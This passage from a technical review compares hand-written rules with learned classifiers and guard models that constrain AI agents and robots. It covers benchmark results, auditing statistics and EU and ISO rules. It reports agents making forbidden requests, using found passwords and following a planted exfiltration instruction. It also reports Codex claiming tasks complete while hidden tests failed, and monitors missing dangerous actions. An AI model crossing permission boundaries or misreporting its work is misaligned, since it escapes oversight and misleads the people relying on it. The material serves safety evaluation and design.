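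An alternative called Caper first runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the container returns to its earlier state.

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare Caper with auto mode and with CARE, which applies written rules and sends unclear cases to a language model. The first benchmark contains 682 ordinary development tasks with a hidden risk. The second, which the team built, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each of these 102 tasks also has a harmless version with the same request and command.

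| | Development tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In this test, auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open model, as the agent, so these figures describe auto mode's design and not Anthropic's models. The design was not meaningfully better than CARE on ordinary tasks. When the team replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper and kept the same models, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

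A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. Without the record of effects, Caper's own reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Running commands in advance also has limits, because a container can't undo a message that has already left it. The test didn't include attackers who adapt to Caper, such as by writing a tool that behaves well until it runs outside the container.

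### An instruction file compared with an enforced gate

Many teams also write security rules in a file that the agent reads when it starts work, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. No separate mechanism enforces these rules, since the agent interprets the file and decides whether to follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of this kind with a gate that blocked forbidden requests using a fixed list. The agents ran with their permission prompts turned off, so neither auto mode nor Auto-review was involved.

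Three agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, worked on tasks that gave them a reason to cross a boundary. In one task, the approved route rejected the request and a forbidden route would have worked. In another, an old password had expired and a nearby file contained one with broader access. A third contained a planted instruction to send a password elsewhere.

| | No file | File with security rules | Neutral file |
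|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Runs with a forbidden request | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Runs in which one reached the service | 0 | 0 | 7 |

OpenCode was the only agent to make forbidden requests, which it did in five runs, and the gate stopped all of them. These numbers don't show whether the file changed the agents' behaviour. Dhuri had planned to run the first two groups both with and without the gate, but an error in the script left the gate on every time. The difference between three attempts and two is also too small to mean anything. One result suggests the file had some influence. Without the file, in all five runs of one task, OpenCode used a password it had found. With the file, there was only one attempt to use a password, and the gate blocked it.

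The file also unexpectedly made one agent worse at ordinary programming tasks. Dhuri gave four agents such tasks and checked their work with hidden tests. Codex passed 99.0% of the tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One line in the file required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that sending one twice would have no extra effect. Codex applied this line to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, although another line required agents to do exactly what the task asked. The hidden tests, which sent no key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete although more than half of the hidden tests had failed.

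Dhuri's gate worked because every boundary in the experiment could be listed in advance, which isn't possible for many of the rules that teams write. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files, and an automatic count matched only 16.6% of them to a control built into Claude Code. That figure was too high, because only about a third of the matches held up when people checked a sample. The count included any rule that mentioned a command or file that Claude Code could block, even if the rule depended on something else. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which Claude Code's permission patterns don't inspect.

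## Which kind carries over better to a new agent, task or policy?

How well a constraint carries over depends on whether the agent, its tools or sensors, the place or task, or the policy itself has changed. The common claims that written rules don't transfer and that learned models generalise are therefore both too broad.

A written rule has a text, such as "no refund above $500", and a connection to a particular system. The connection specifies which tool issues refunds, which argument holds the amount, and which currency it is in. A company can quickly copy the text to a new system, but an engineer has to rebuild the connection. Learned models don't separate the two as cleanly. Some take the policy as text in their prompt, but they also depend on the kinds of records and policies they were trained on.

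| What changes | Written constraint | Learned constraint model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Usually nothing, if the tools stay the same | The operator tests the model again and resets its threshold |
| Tools or sensors | Engineers reconnect each rule to the new data | Engineers convert the new data to the old format, or developers retrain the model |
| Place or task | Engineers reset parameters and write rules for new situations | Someone labels local cases, then recalibrates or retrains the model |
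| Policy | The policy's owner edits the rule, and engineers supply any new facts it needs | The operator edits the prompt and tests again, or developers retrain the model |

### A new agent under the same rules

A gate that checks only the tool call and the database works the same way no matter which model proposed the call. Sankar and colleagues used the same Lean rules for five Qwen models, and Yu and colleagues ran their compiled gates with both Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3.

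Some written rules are harder to move to a new agent because they rely on information from the agent itself. The driving rules of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use the network's list of detected objects and its planned path. Most of those rules would have no input if a new network output only steering and braking commands.

A learned guard can fail with a new agent even if the tools stay the same, because the agent may attempt different actions or write its commands differently. Earlier test results and calibrated thresholds may then no longer apply, so someone has to collect and label the new agent's actions.

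*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a single classifier that serves many agents, each with its own lists of allowed and blocked intents. A new version of the lists first runs in shadow mode, on a sample of real traffic and without affecting users, so people can compare its decisions with those of the current version. It takes over only after it meets set targets for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. The classifier moves easily between agents partly because people write and test a separate policy for each one.

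### New tools and sensors

When a factory replaces a laser scanner, the formula for the safe distance between robot and person stays the same, but an engineer has to measure the new scanner's reaction time and position error and enter them into the formula.

Rules about tool calls need a similar step. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) start *AgentPolicyForge* from templates such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". To apply this one, they choose a transfer tool, its amount argument and a limit of $500. As in LEANGUARD, an adapter supplies the data, and the template applies only if the fields it needs exist. In 698 simulated applications, they paired policies with calls meant to follow or break them. About one in seven of the 6,603 pairs failed a check that the policy fitted the tools and that a valid call could follow or break it as intended.

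When the rules don't cover a new tool, a ban such as the `git push` rule lets the tool through, which can be dangerous, while an outdated allowlist blocks it, which is merely inconvenient.

Learned guards can also fail badly when their input changes. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained PolicyGuard-4B to judge from a record of a web agent's actions whether the agent broke a given policy. It was right in 90.1% of cases on its own benchmark. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) reported that its F1 score was 87.6 out of 100 on that benchmark but 7.1 on ATBench, a collection of longer agent records in another format. The two benchmarks also differ in subject, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

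Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 public safety cases as conversations, tool-use records and exchanges between several agents. They trained a small guard model to treat different versions of the same case alike. Training on these varied formats raised its F1 score from 9.8 to 66.4 on ATBench and from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuard-4B's benchmark, where PolicyGuard-4B itself still did much better.

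This training also brought the guard's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, cutting the average gap on ATBench from 49 percentage points to 8. Every public guard they tested had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one of three benchmarks. An operator who keeps the old blocking threshold after the format changes may therefore get a very different miss rate.

### A new place or task

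PolicyGuard-4B did much better when only the website changed. Wen and colleagues divided their data into five domains: shopping, shop administration, a forum, a map service and a software platform. They tested the model on each domain in turn after training it on the other four. Its average accuracy was 93.3% in familiar domains and 90.8% in new ones. All the records came from one web agent and used the same text format, so this is good evidence that the model generalises across sites, but not across agents or tools.

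Robots have a comparable limit. The filter trained on Skittles failed with stiffer bags of M&M's. Written driving rules also need local adjustment, because engineers have to choose a braking rate that suits the roads. But rules can carry over better than the network they protect. The five driving rules roughly halved the drop in the network's success rate between familiar and unfamiliar routes.

### AgentPolicyForge's test of new applications

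Shang and colleagues built a larger test of policy guards using Agent World Model, a set of 1,000 simulated applications with databases that a program can reset. They first specify an intended tool call that either follows the policy or breaks one rule, for example by transferring $800 when the limit is $500. One language model turns this specification into an ordinary request. A second model, which is not given the policy, responds with a tool call. The system runs the call, records what happened and labels the call as compliant or violating.

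Every violating call in the test uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of these calls. For each test case, a written check had to reach a definite verdict, and a person had to approve the label a language model proposed.

The team trained a guard based on Qwen3-14B for ten rounds. In each round, the model that writes requests used a store of attack strategies, and the guard trained on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls, including some it had misjudged. Strategies that passed a test on the training applications were added to the store for later rounds.

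The table shows the share of violating requests that succeeded and the share of harmless requests that a guard blocked or the agent refused. "In" and "out" mean inside and outside the training domains.

| | Violations, in | Violations, out | Harmless blocked, in | Harmless blocked, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
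| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 28.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5, the agent in the first two rows, regulated itself fairly well once it had the policy. The trained guard let through about 40% fewer violations than the agent did and blocked fewer harmless requests. The comparison is uneven because the agent could revise its plans, while the guards judged a fixed set of calls.

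Part of the gain came from a change in how readily the guard blocked. The guard can return "verify" as well as "block", but in the table only "block" stops a call. If "verify" also stops a call, the untrained model lets through 3.2% of violations in the training domains and blocks 14.6% of harmless requests. The trained model does only slightly better, at 3.0% and 12.5%. An operator who could accept that many false blocks would therefore get most of the protection without retraining, by treating "verify" as a block.

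The trained guard did equally well outside its training domains, but this was a weak test of how well it carries over. The team sorted applications into groups by name and kept some groups out of training. The simulation platform, the ten policy families, the templates and the agent that proposed the calls all stayed the same. Five of the seven systems in the table let through fewer violations in the new domains, so the new applications were apparently no harder.

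A small pilot used 180 cases in which another language model simulated the tools' responses. The trained guard missed 2 of 90 violations, compared with 18 before training, but it also blocked 43 of 90 compliant calls, up from 31. A company that moved this guard to such a system would have to recalibrate or retrain it to make it usable.

Shang and colleagues did not compare their guard with a complete set of written checks. The test favours written checks because it includes only cases that code could settle. They trained a guard because many companies have policies in prose but no corresponding code.

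### A changed policy

Lowering the refund limit in a hand-written mask from $500 to $300 means changing one number, and the effect is predictable. A guard that takes the policy as text can also be updated by editing that text, but it may not follow the new version.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took cases that broke a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply user-written policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases and kept enforcing the deleted rules in the rest. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

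In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found that guards such as Llama Guard overfit to their training policies, even though users can supply new ones. When the policies were varied during training, a model with one billion parameters matched or beat guards with eight billion on unfamiliar policies. But the model's developer has to do that training, and a company that changes its policy may have only a few examples of what went wrong. *LiSA* (2026) points out that occasional user reports are a poor basis for retraining, so it leaves the guard fixed and organises the reports into a form the guard can reuse.

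Permissions can also change while the policy stays the same. An employee may approve a refund while a manager's delegation is active, for example, but not after the manager withdraws it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether guards respond to such changes. Each of their scenarios has one operation and four sets of evidence, two that authorise it and two that don't. Three security experts labelled every case. The test set contained 80 authorised and 80 forbidden requests:

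| | Forbidden requests allowed | Authorised requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 47 | 46 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Two models made no errors on the test, so a learned guard can follow a change in permission. PolicyGuard-4B allowed forbidden and authorised requests about equally often. It gave no usable answer to the other 67 requests, so it never refused one. It was trained on records of completed actions, but the test required it to judge proposed ones. Qwen3Guard, which classifies harmful content, served only as a control because it could not take a custom policy.

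A perfect score on these scenarios did not guarantee success with policies in another notation. Jing and colleagues also tested the models on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate written access rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%. GPT-OSS Safeguard was right on 84.2% and wrongly denied 174 of 767 authorised requests. In one of these, it refused to let an employee view an expense she had submitted, although the policy lets submitters edit and editors view. OpenFGA and Cedar reproduced every label, as expected, because their own rules define the right answer.

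Connecting written rules to scenarios in ordinary language can take a lot of work. Jing and colleagues wrote a formal rule for each of the 50 scenarios and linked the rules to 3,145 facts in the text, about 16 for each set of evidence. The rules then gave the same answer as the experts in 198 of 200 cases. They gave no answer in the other two because the evidence did not restate who had issued an approval. The experts had inferred the issuer from context, but the rules needed it stated explicitly.

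### A robot filter that takes a new constraint

The robot filters described earlier learned one definition of failure, and changing it meant training a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that takes its constraint from an image. For example, a user who doesn't want sweets in one corner of a table shows the robot an image of sweets in that corner.

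The filter encodes the picture as a latent $z_c$ and compares it with the current latent $z$. This comparison replaces the fixed classifier in the value function given earlier:

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is a version of the latent produced by a small extra network, which is trained so that similarity reflects how close the objects' positions are. The filter's training uses random images from the robot's recordings as constraints. With a value threshold of $-0.8$, for example, the filter intervenes when even the best actions would lead to a scene whose similarity to the constraint image is 0.8 or more. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from pairs of images labelled as similar, so an operator can make the filter stricter without retraining it.

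In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter with 50 constraint images. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe states equal weight, was 94.2%. A filter trained for a single constraint reached 96.5% on that constraint. Without the extra network, the adaptable filter's accuracy fell to 75.5%.

The team replayed 30 recordings on a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, using different forbidden areas. With the adaptable filter, the sweets were too close to the forbidden area in fewer than 2% of recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one area, did worse. When the forbidden area lay between two of the areas they were trained for, only the adaptable filter detected the danger.

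The picture has to resemble images from the world model's training, so a new kind of hazard still requires new recordings. The extra network also needs detailed labels, and in the sweeping task these recorded only the objects' positions, so a user could forbid a different area of the table but couldn't use a picture to forbid sweeping too fast. If the robot could reliably locate the sweets, a person could also write the same constraint as coordinates.

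## How can an outsider check each kind?

An outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or an accident investigator, may want to know what a constraint will do in a case that hasn't come up yet. After an incident, they may ask why it allowed or blocked an action. They may also need to confirm that the constraint running today is the one somebody tested. A constraint can be easy to check in one of these ways and hard in another. For example, anyone with two copies of a neural network can check whether they are identical, even if nobody can predict what they will block.

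### Predicting a decision

An auditor can predict what a written rule will do by applying it to an imagined case. Someone who has LEANGUARD's rules and the shop's records can work out that the gate will refuse to send the lamp refund to a new card. A computer can run the same rules on thousands of invented orders without touching a real account. A proof like LEANGUARD's covers every possible call, including untested ones.

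Such a proof shows that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules express what people meant. A gate with a valid proof could still enforce a backwards rule, like the one in NOMOS that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. To check what the rules were meant to do, an auditor has to ask the people responsible for the policy. The auditor can show them cases without the gate's verdicts, ask what should happen in each, and investigate where their answers differ from the verdicts. This can find mistakes only in the cases the auditor chooses.

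A learned model has no rules to read, so the auditor has to run it on cases and count its errors.

### What a count of misses can establish

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, or about 9. The Wilson interval gives a range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent cases, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

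where $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. With 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. With 90 misses in 520 cases, it would run from 14% to 21%.

A test with no misses still leaves room for a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

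$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor needs about 300 dangerous cases without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 3,000 real examples requires sorting through about three million actions.

Repeating a test case adds less evidence than testing a new one. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs for one model were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

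Neither calculation covers a change in the mix of cases, and neither do conformal certificates. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of plainly dangerous commands and 65% of those where the user's consent is in doubt. If a fifth of the dangerous test cases are of the second kind, the overall miss rate is 17%. If four-fifths of the dangerous commands at a particular company are of the second kind, the same classifier misses 53% of them. Testing more cases from the original mix would only measure the 17% more precisely.

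Test designers often deliberately choose an unrepresentative mix of cases. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, uses a validation set with extra violations to measure how well a judge recognises them. The share of violations in that set therefore isn't an estimate of how common they are in real use.

An overall error rate also doesn't show which cases the errors fall on. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that label online comments. Models with the same number of errors can support very different conclusions, depending on which comments they mislabel. Similarly, two classifiers could each miss 17 of 100 dangerous commands, with one missing a few of every type and the other missing every database deletion. To detect this difference, an auditor has to test each type of command separately, with enough cases of each.

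### Reconstructing a decision

To explain a past decision, an auditor needs a record made at the time. The useful contents differ between the two kinds of constraint:

| | Written rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Refund denied | Branch deletion blocked |
| Stated basis | Identifier of the rule that failed | Score and threshold, or a written rationale |
| Input | The proposed card and the order's original payment method | Everything the model received, including its instructions |
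| Version | Rules, evaluator and adapter | Model, prompt, threshold and settings |

An auditor can replay the refund decision by running the recorded version of the rules on the recorded facts. The record has to contain the facts themselves, because the database may have changed since. If the verdict is the same, the auditor can replace the new card with the original one and confirm that the gate would have allowed the refund. If the verdict differs, the record is incomplete or wrong, or different software made the decision.

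Replay doesn't show that the recorded facts were true. If the adapter read the wrong customer's order, the replay would reproduce the same mistake.

To replay a classifier's decision, an outsider needs the same model and the same full input. Even then, the verdict can vary if the model picks its words partly at random. Running it 20 times shows how often it would block the action, but not why it did so on that occasion. A score of 0.91 with a threshold of 0.8 shows that the score was too high, without explaining what made it high.

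A written rationale is more informative but may not give the real cause of the verdict. If the model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the verdict. If it reasons first, as in the second stage of auto mode, the reasoning can affect the verdict, but so can factors the model never mentions. For example, a model might block the deletion of a branch and explain that the deletion is irreversible, when it would have allowed the same deletion if the branch's name had not contained "production". An auditor can test for this by changing the name and running the model again.

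Many decisions come without a rationale. Auto mode, for instance, gives none for an action that its first stage allows. After an accident, the investigator will usually be examining an action the classifier allowed, so there may be no explanation.

### Changing one piece of evidence

Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, built a test on this idea while auditing a system that organises data from two brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia. Many columns in the data have short, undocumented names. One column holds diagnosis codes, with no record of whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. For each item, a language model proposes a label and an action, such as accepting the label or passing the case to a person. A written gate then checks whether the evidence justifies adding the proposal to the data.

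The usual measure of such a system is how often its labels match a reference set. The team ran two models on 230 decisions, with and without an earlier proposal that the model was supposed to check:

| | Gemma 4, proposal hidden | Gemma 4, proposal shown | Qwen3, proposal hidden | Qwen3, proposal shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches the reference | 85.7% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| Action matches the reference | 40.9% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 37.4% |
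| Unsafe proposals | 37.8% | 19.1% | 20.0% | 35.2% |

An unsafe proposal is one that tries to commit a change the evidence doesn't justify. Gemma 4's unsafe proposals fell by half although its labels hardly improved, and Qwen3's became more common even as its labels got better. An auditor who checked only the labels would have missed both changes. These figures cover proposals before the gate checked them, so they don't measure how many errors reached the data.

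For the changed-evidence test, the team built 58 pairs of cases that differed in one decisive piece of evidence. A system scored on a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. A control program that repeated its first answer was right on every original case but scored zero on the pairs, so an accuracy test on the originals alone could not have exposed it. The written gate scored on 55 of the 58 pairs. In the other three, it answered the original case incorrectly and the changed case correctly.

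The results show that this test can catch a system that ignores the evidence. The team did not run it on the language models, so the results don't tell us whether those models respond to changed evidence. Some learned guards might do badly on it, since DynaGuard-8B often kept enforcing deleted rules.

The team drafted the reference answers for the 230 decisions and expanded them with fixed rules, without expert review, so matching them shows consistency but doesn't establish correctness. The gate could also be too cautious. With Gemma 4, it left the meaning of one study's diagnosis codes unresolved, which made all 157 rows unusable for the analysis, even though the model's proposed meaning matched the one already in use.

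### Showing that a constraint stayed the same

An auditor can check whether a file has changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single character. This works equally well for a list of rules and for the weights of a neural network. But the hash has to cover everything that affects the decision, including a gate's adapter and a classifier's prompt and threshold.

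Customers who use a classifier over the internet usually can't hash its weights. They can rely on the version name the provider reports, or regularly rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the verdicts. If 1,000 independent cases all give the same verdicts as before, the share of changed verdicts is below about 0.3% by the 3/n calculation, but only for cases like those in the set. Some verdicts may vary between runs without any update, so the customer first has to measure that variation.

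A test result applies only to the version tested. For example, the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured is only for the April 2026 version of auto mode.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

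This duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 because the supporting standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws. An ordinary coding assistant may not count as high-risk.

The Act lists specific items to log, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. A log could therefore meet the general wording but lack data an auditor needs for a replay. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

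*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. A permission gate would therefore also need to record who approved an action and what information they had.

Industrial robots will follow separate rules because the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation already contains more specific logging duties. Machines have to log the versions of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that log for five years. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, it also has to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. These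 logs are for national authorities that make a reasoned request, not for customers or the public. The older machinery directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

### Functional safety for robots and vehicles

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of ensuring that a protective function works when someone needs it. For industrial robots, the older standards required a single performance level, PL d, for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 instead lists individual safety functions and assigns a level to each, as IBF Solutions explains.

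PL d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the reliability of the parts and how they are connected. That calculation suits a laser scanner that stops a robot, but it doesn't cover the mistakes of a learned filter, which can misjudge an image even when every part works.

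The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO, 2024) separates AI used inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The filter that watched for spilled Skittles would be the first kind, and a written distance limit around a learned robot would be the second. ISO's more detailed guidance, with examples of how to apply functional safety to AI, was still a committee draft in April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers how to apply the ISO 26262 functional-safety series to AI systems.

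A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars on the road, and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

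The March 2026 draft of one of these regulations set no numerical performance requirements and prescribed no particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could thus use written rules, a learned check or both, as long as it could justify the choice. The draft also required the recorded data to be protected against manipulation. A provision in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, which would let investigators read it without the manufacturer's own tools.

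The other regulation, which covers the approval of new vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

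## How can rules and learned models be combined?

Many deployed systems already use both hand-written rules and learned constraint models. The guarantees these systems can offer depend mainly on which part makes the final decision about an action, and on whether the parts make mistakes on the same cases.

| Arrangement | Inherited from the written part | Inherited from the learned part |
|---|---|---|
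| Rules decide the clear cases and a classifier decides the rest | Predictable verdicts, and any gaps in the allow rules | Misses and false blocks on the remaining actions |
| A learned model perceives and written rules decide | Decisions an auditor can replay | Wrong facts |
| A language model drafts rules and code enforces them | Exact enforcement | Missing or mistaken rules |
| A learned signal sets how strict a written filter is | The filter's guarantee, while its assumptions hold | Too much or too little caution |
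| Hard prohibitions override a classifier's approval | Certain refusal of the listed actions | Misses and false blocks on everything else |

### Rules first, then a classifier

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a typical two-stage filter for tool calls. Written rules first block certain tools, dangerous arguments such as `rm -rf`, and known injection phrases, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Calls that pass go to a small language model, trained on 273 labelled examples, which takes about 800 milliseconds. Calls to tools that the designers consider safe, such as web search, skip the model to avoid false blocks.

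A classifier can't catch a dangerous action that the rules never send to it. If the rules let through a share $e$ of dangerous actions without review, and the classifier misses a share $m_c$ of the rest, the overall miss rate is

$$m=e+(1-e)\,m_c$$

In the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, $e$ was 36% because edits inside the project folder skipped the classifier, and $m_c$ was 70%, so the overall miss rate was 81%. Even a perfect classifier would have left a miss rate of 36%. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a narrow allow rule can also let a destructive argument through unreviewed. An optional setting suspends the allow rules for shell commands, so the classifier reviews nearly all of those commands, which adds some delay.

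### When two checks judge the same action

Suppose two checks have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and false-block rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and their errors are independent. If either check can block, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it, but a mistake by either one stops an acceptable action:

$$m=m_1m_2,\qquad f=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

If both must agree to block, the reverse holds:

$$m=1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2),\qquad f=f_1f_2$$

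| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 20% | 2% |
| Check B alone | 10% | 3% |
| Either can block | 2% | 4.9% |
| Both must agree | 28% | 0.06% |

Auto mode's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages agree. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, a reduction of about 95%. It also lowered the share of overeager actions caught from 93.4% to 83%, which means it released about 11% of those the first stage had flagged. If these rates applied to 10,000 actions of which 10 were overeager, the second stage would prevent about 810 false blocks and release about one more overeager action. That makes the second stage worth using for actions like deleting a stale branch, but not for actions like deleting a customer database.

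Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, report an example in which either check could block. An agent for paying invoices, built at a hackathon, combined a small language model with checks written in code. The table shows how many invoices it wrongly paid:

| | Final test, 300 bad invoices | Earlier blind test, 600 bad invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
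| Either could hold a payment | 0 | 29 |

If the rules and the model missed invoices independently, multiplying their miss rates would predict about 53 and 98 wrong payments. The combination made fewer, so the two parts evidently tended to miss different invoices. Handschuh and colleagues recommend this arrangement when rules check structured fields, such as amounts, and a model reads the text. Some of the gain may also have come from holding a payment whenever the model gave no usable answer. In the final test, the combination also held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. The developers added more checks after the blind test, so its 29 wrong payments are probably a better guide to new invoices than the later result of zero. The invoices were synthetic, and the figures are the project's own.

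### Correlated failure

For the miss rates to multiply, a miss by one check must not make a miss by the other more likely. If their misses have a correlation of $\phi$, the chance that both miss a dangerous action is

$$m_1m_2+\phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.39, the two checks would together miss 4.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second check would add nothing.

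The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and is the average correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

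$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. People disagreed about many of the items, so the correlation could be higher or lower when models review an agent's actions.

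Training the same model again with a different random seed doesn't make its errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges in the study provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Checks can also fail together because they receive the same information. Both stages of auto mode's classifier read the same input, and only the final instruction differs. The red-light rule on TransFuser has the same weakness, and Waymo's validation layer may have it too.

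Anthropic reduces this problem for prompt injection by giving two checks different inputs. One check scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent. The other, the classifier, never receives those outputs.

A designer who hasn't measured the correlation can still calculate limits on the combined error rates. Ray gives these limits for a gate that blocks when any judge objects. For checks A and B in the earlier table, the combined miss rate could be from zero to 10% and the false-block rate from 3% to 5%. Without evidence about how the errors overlap, the designer can promise only that the miss rate won't exceed 10%.

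### Learned perception and written decisions

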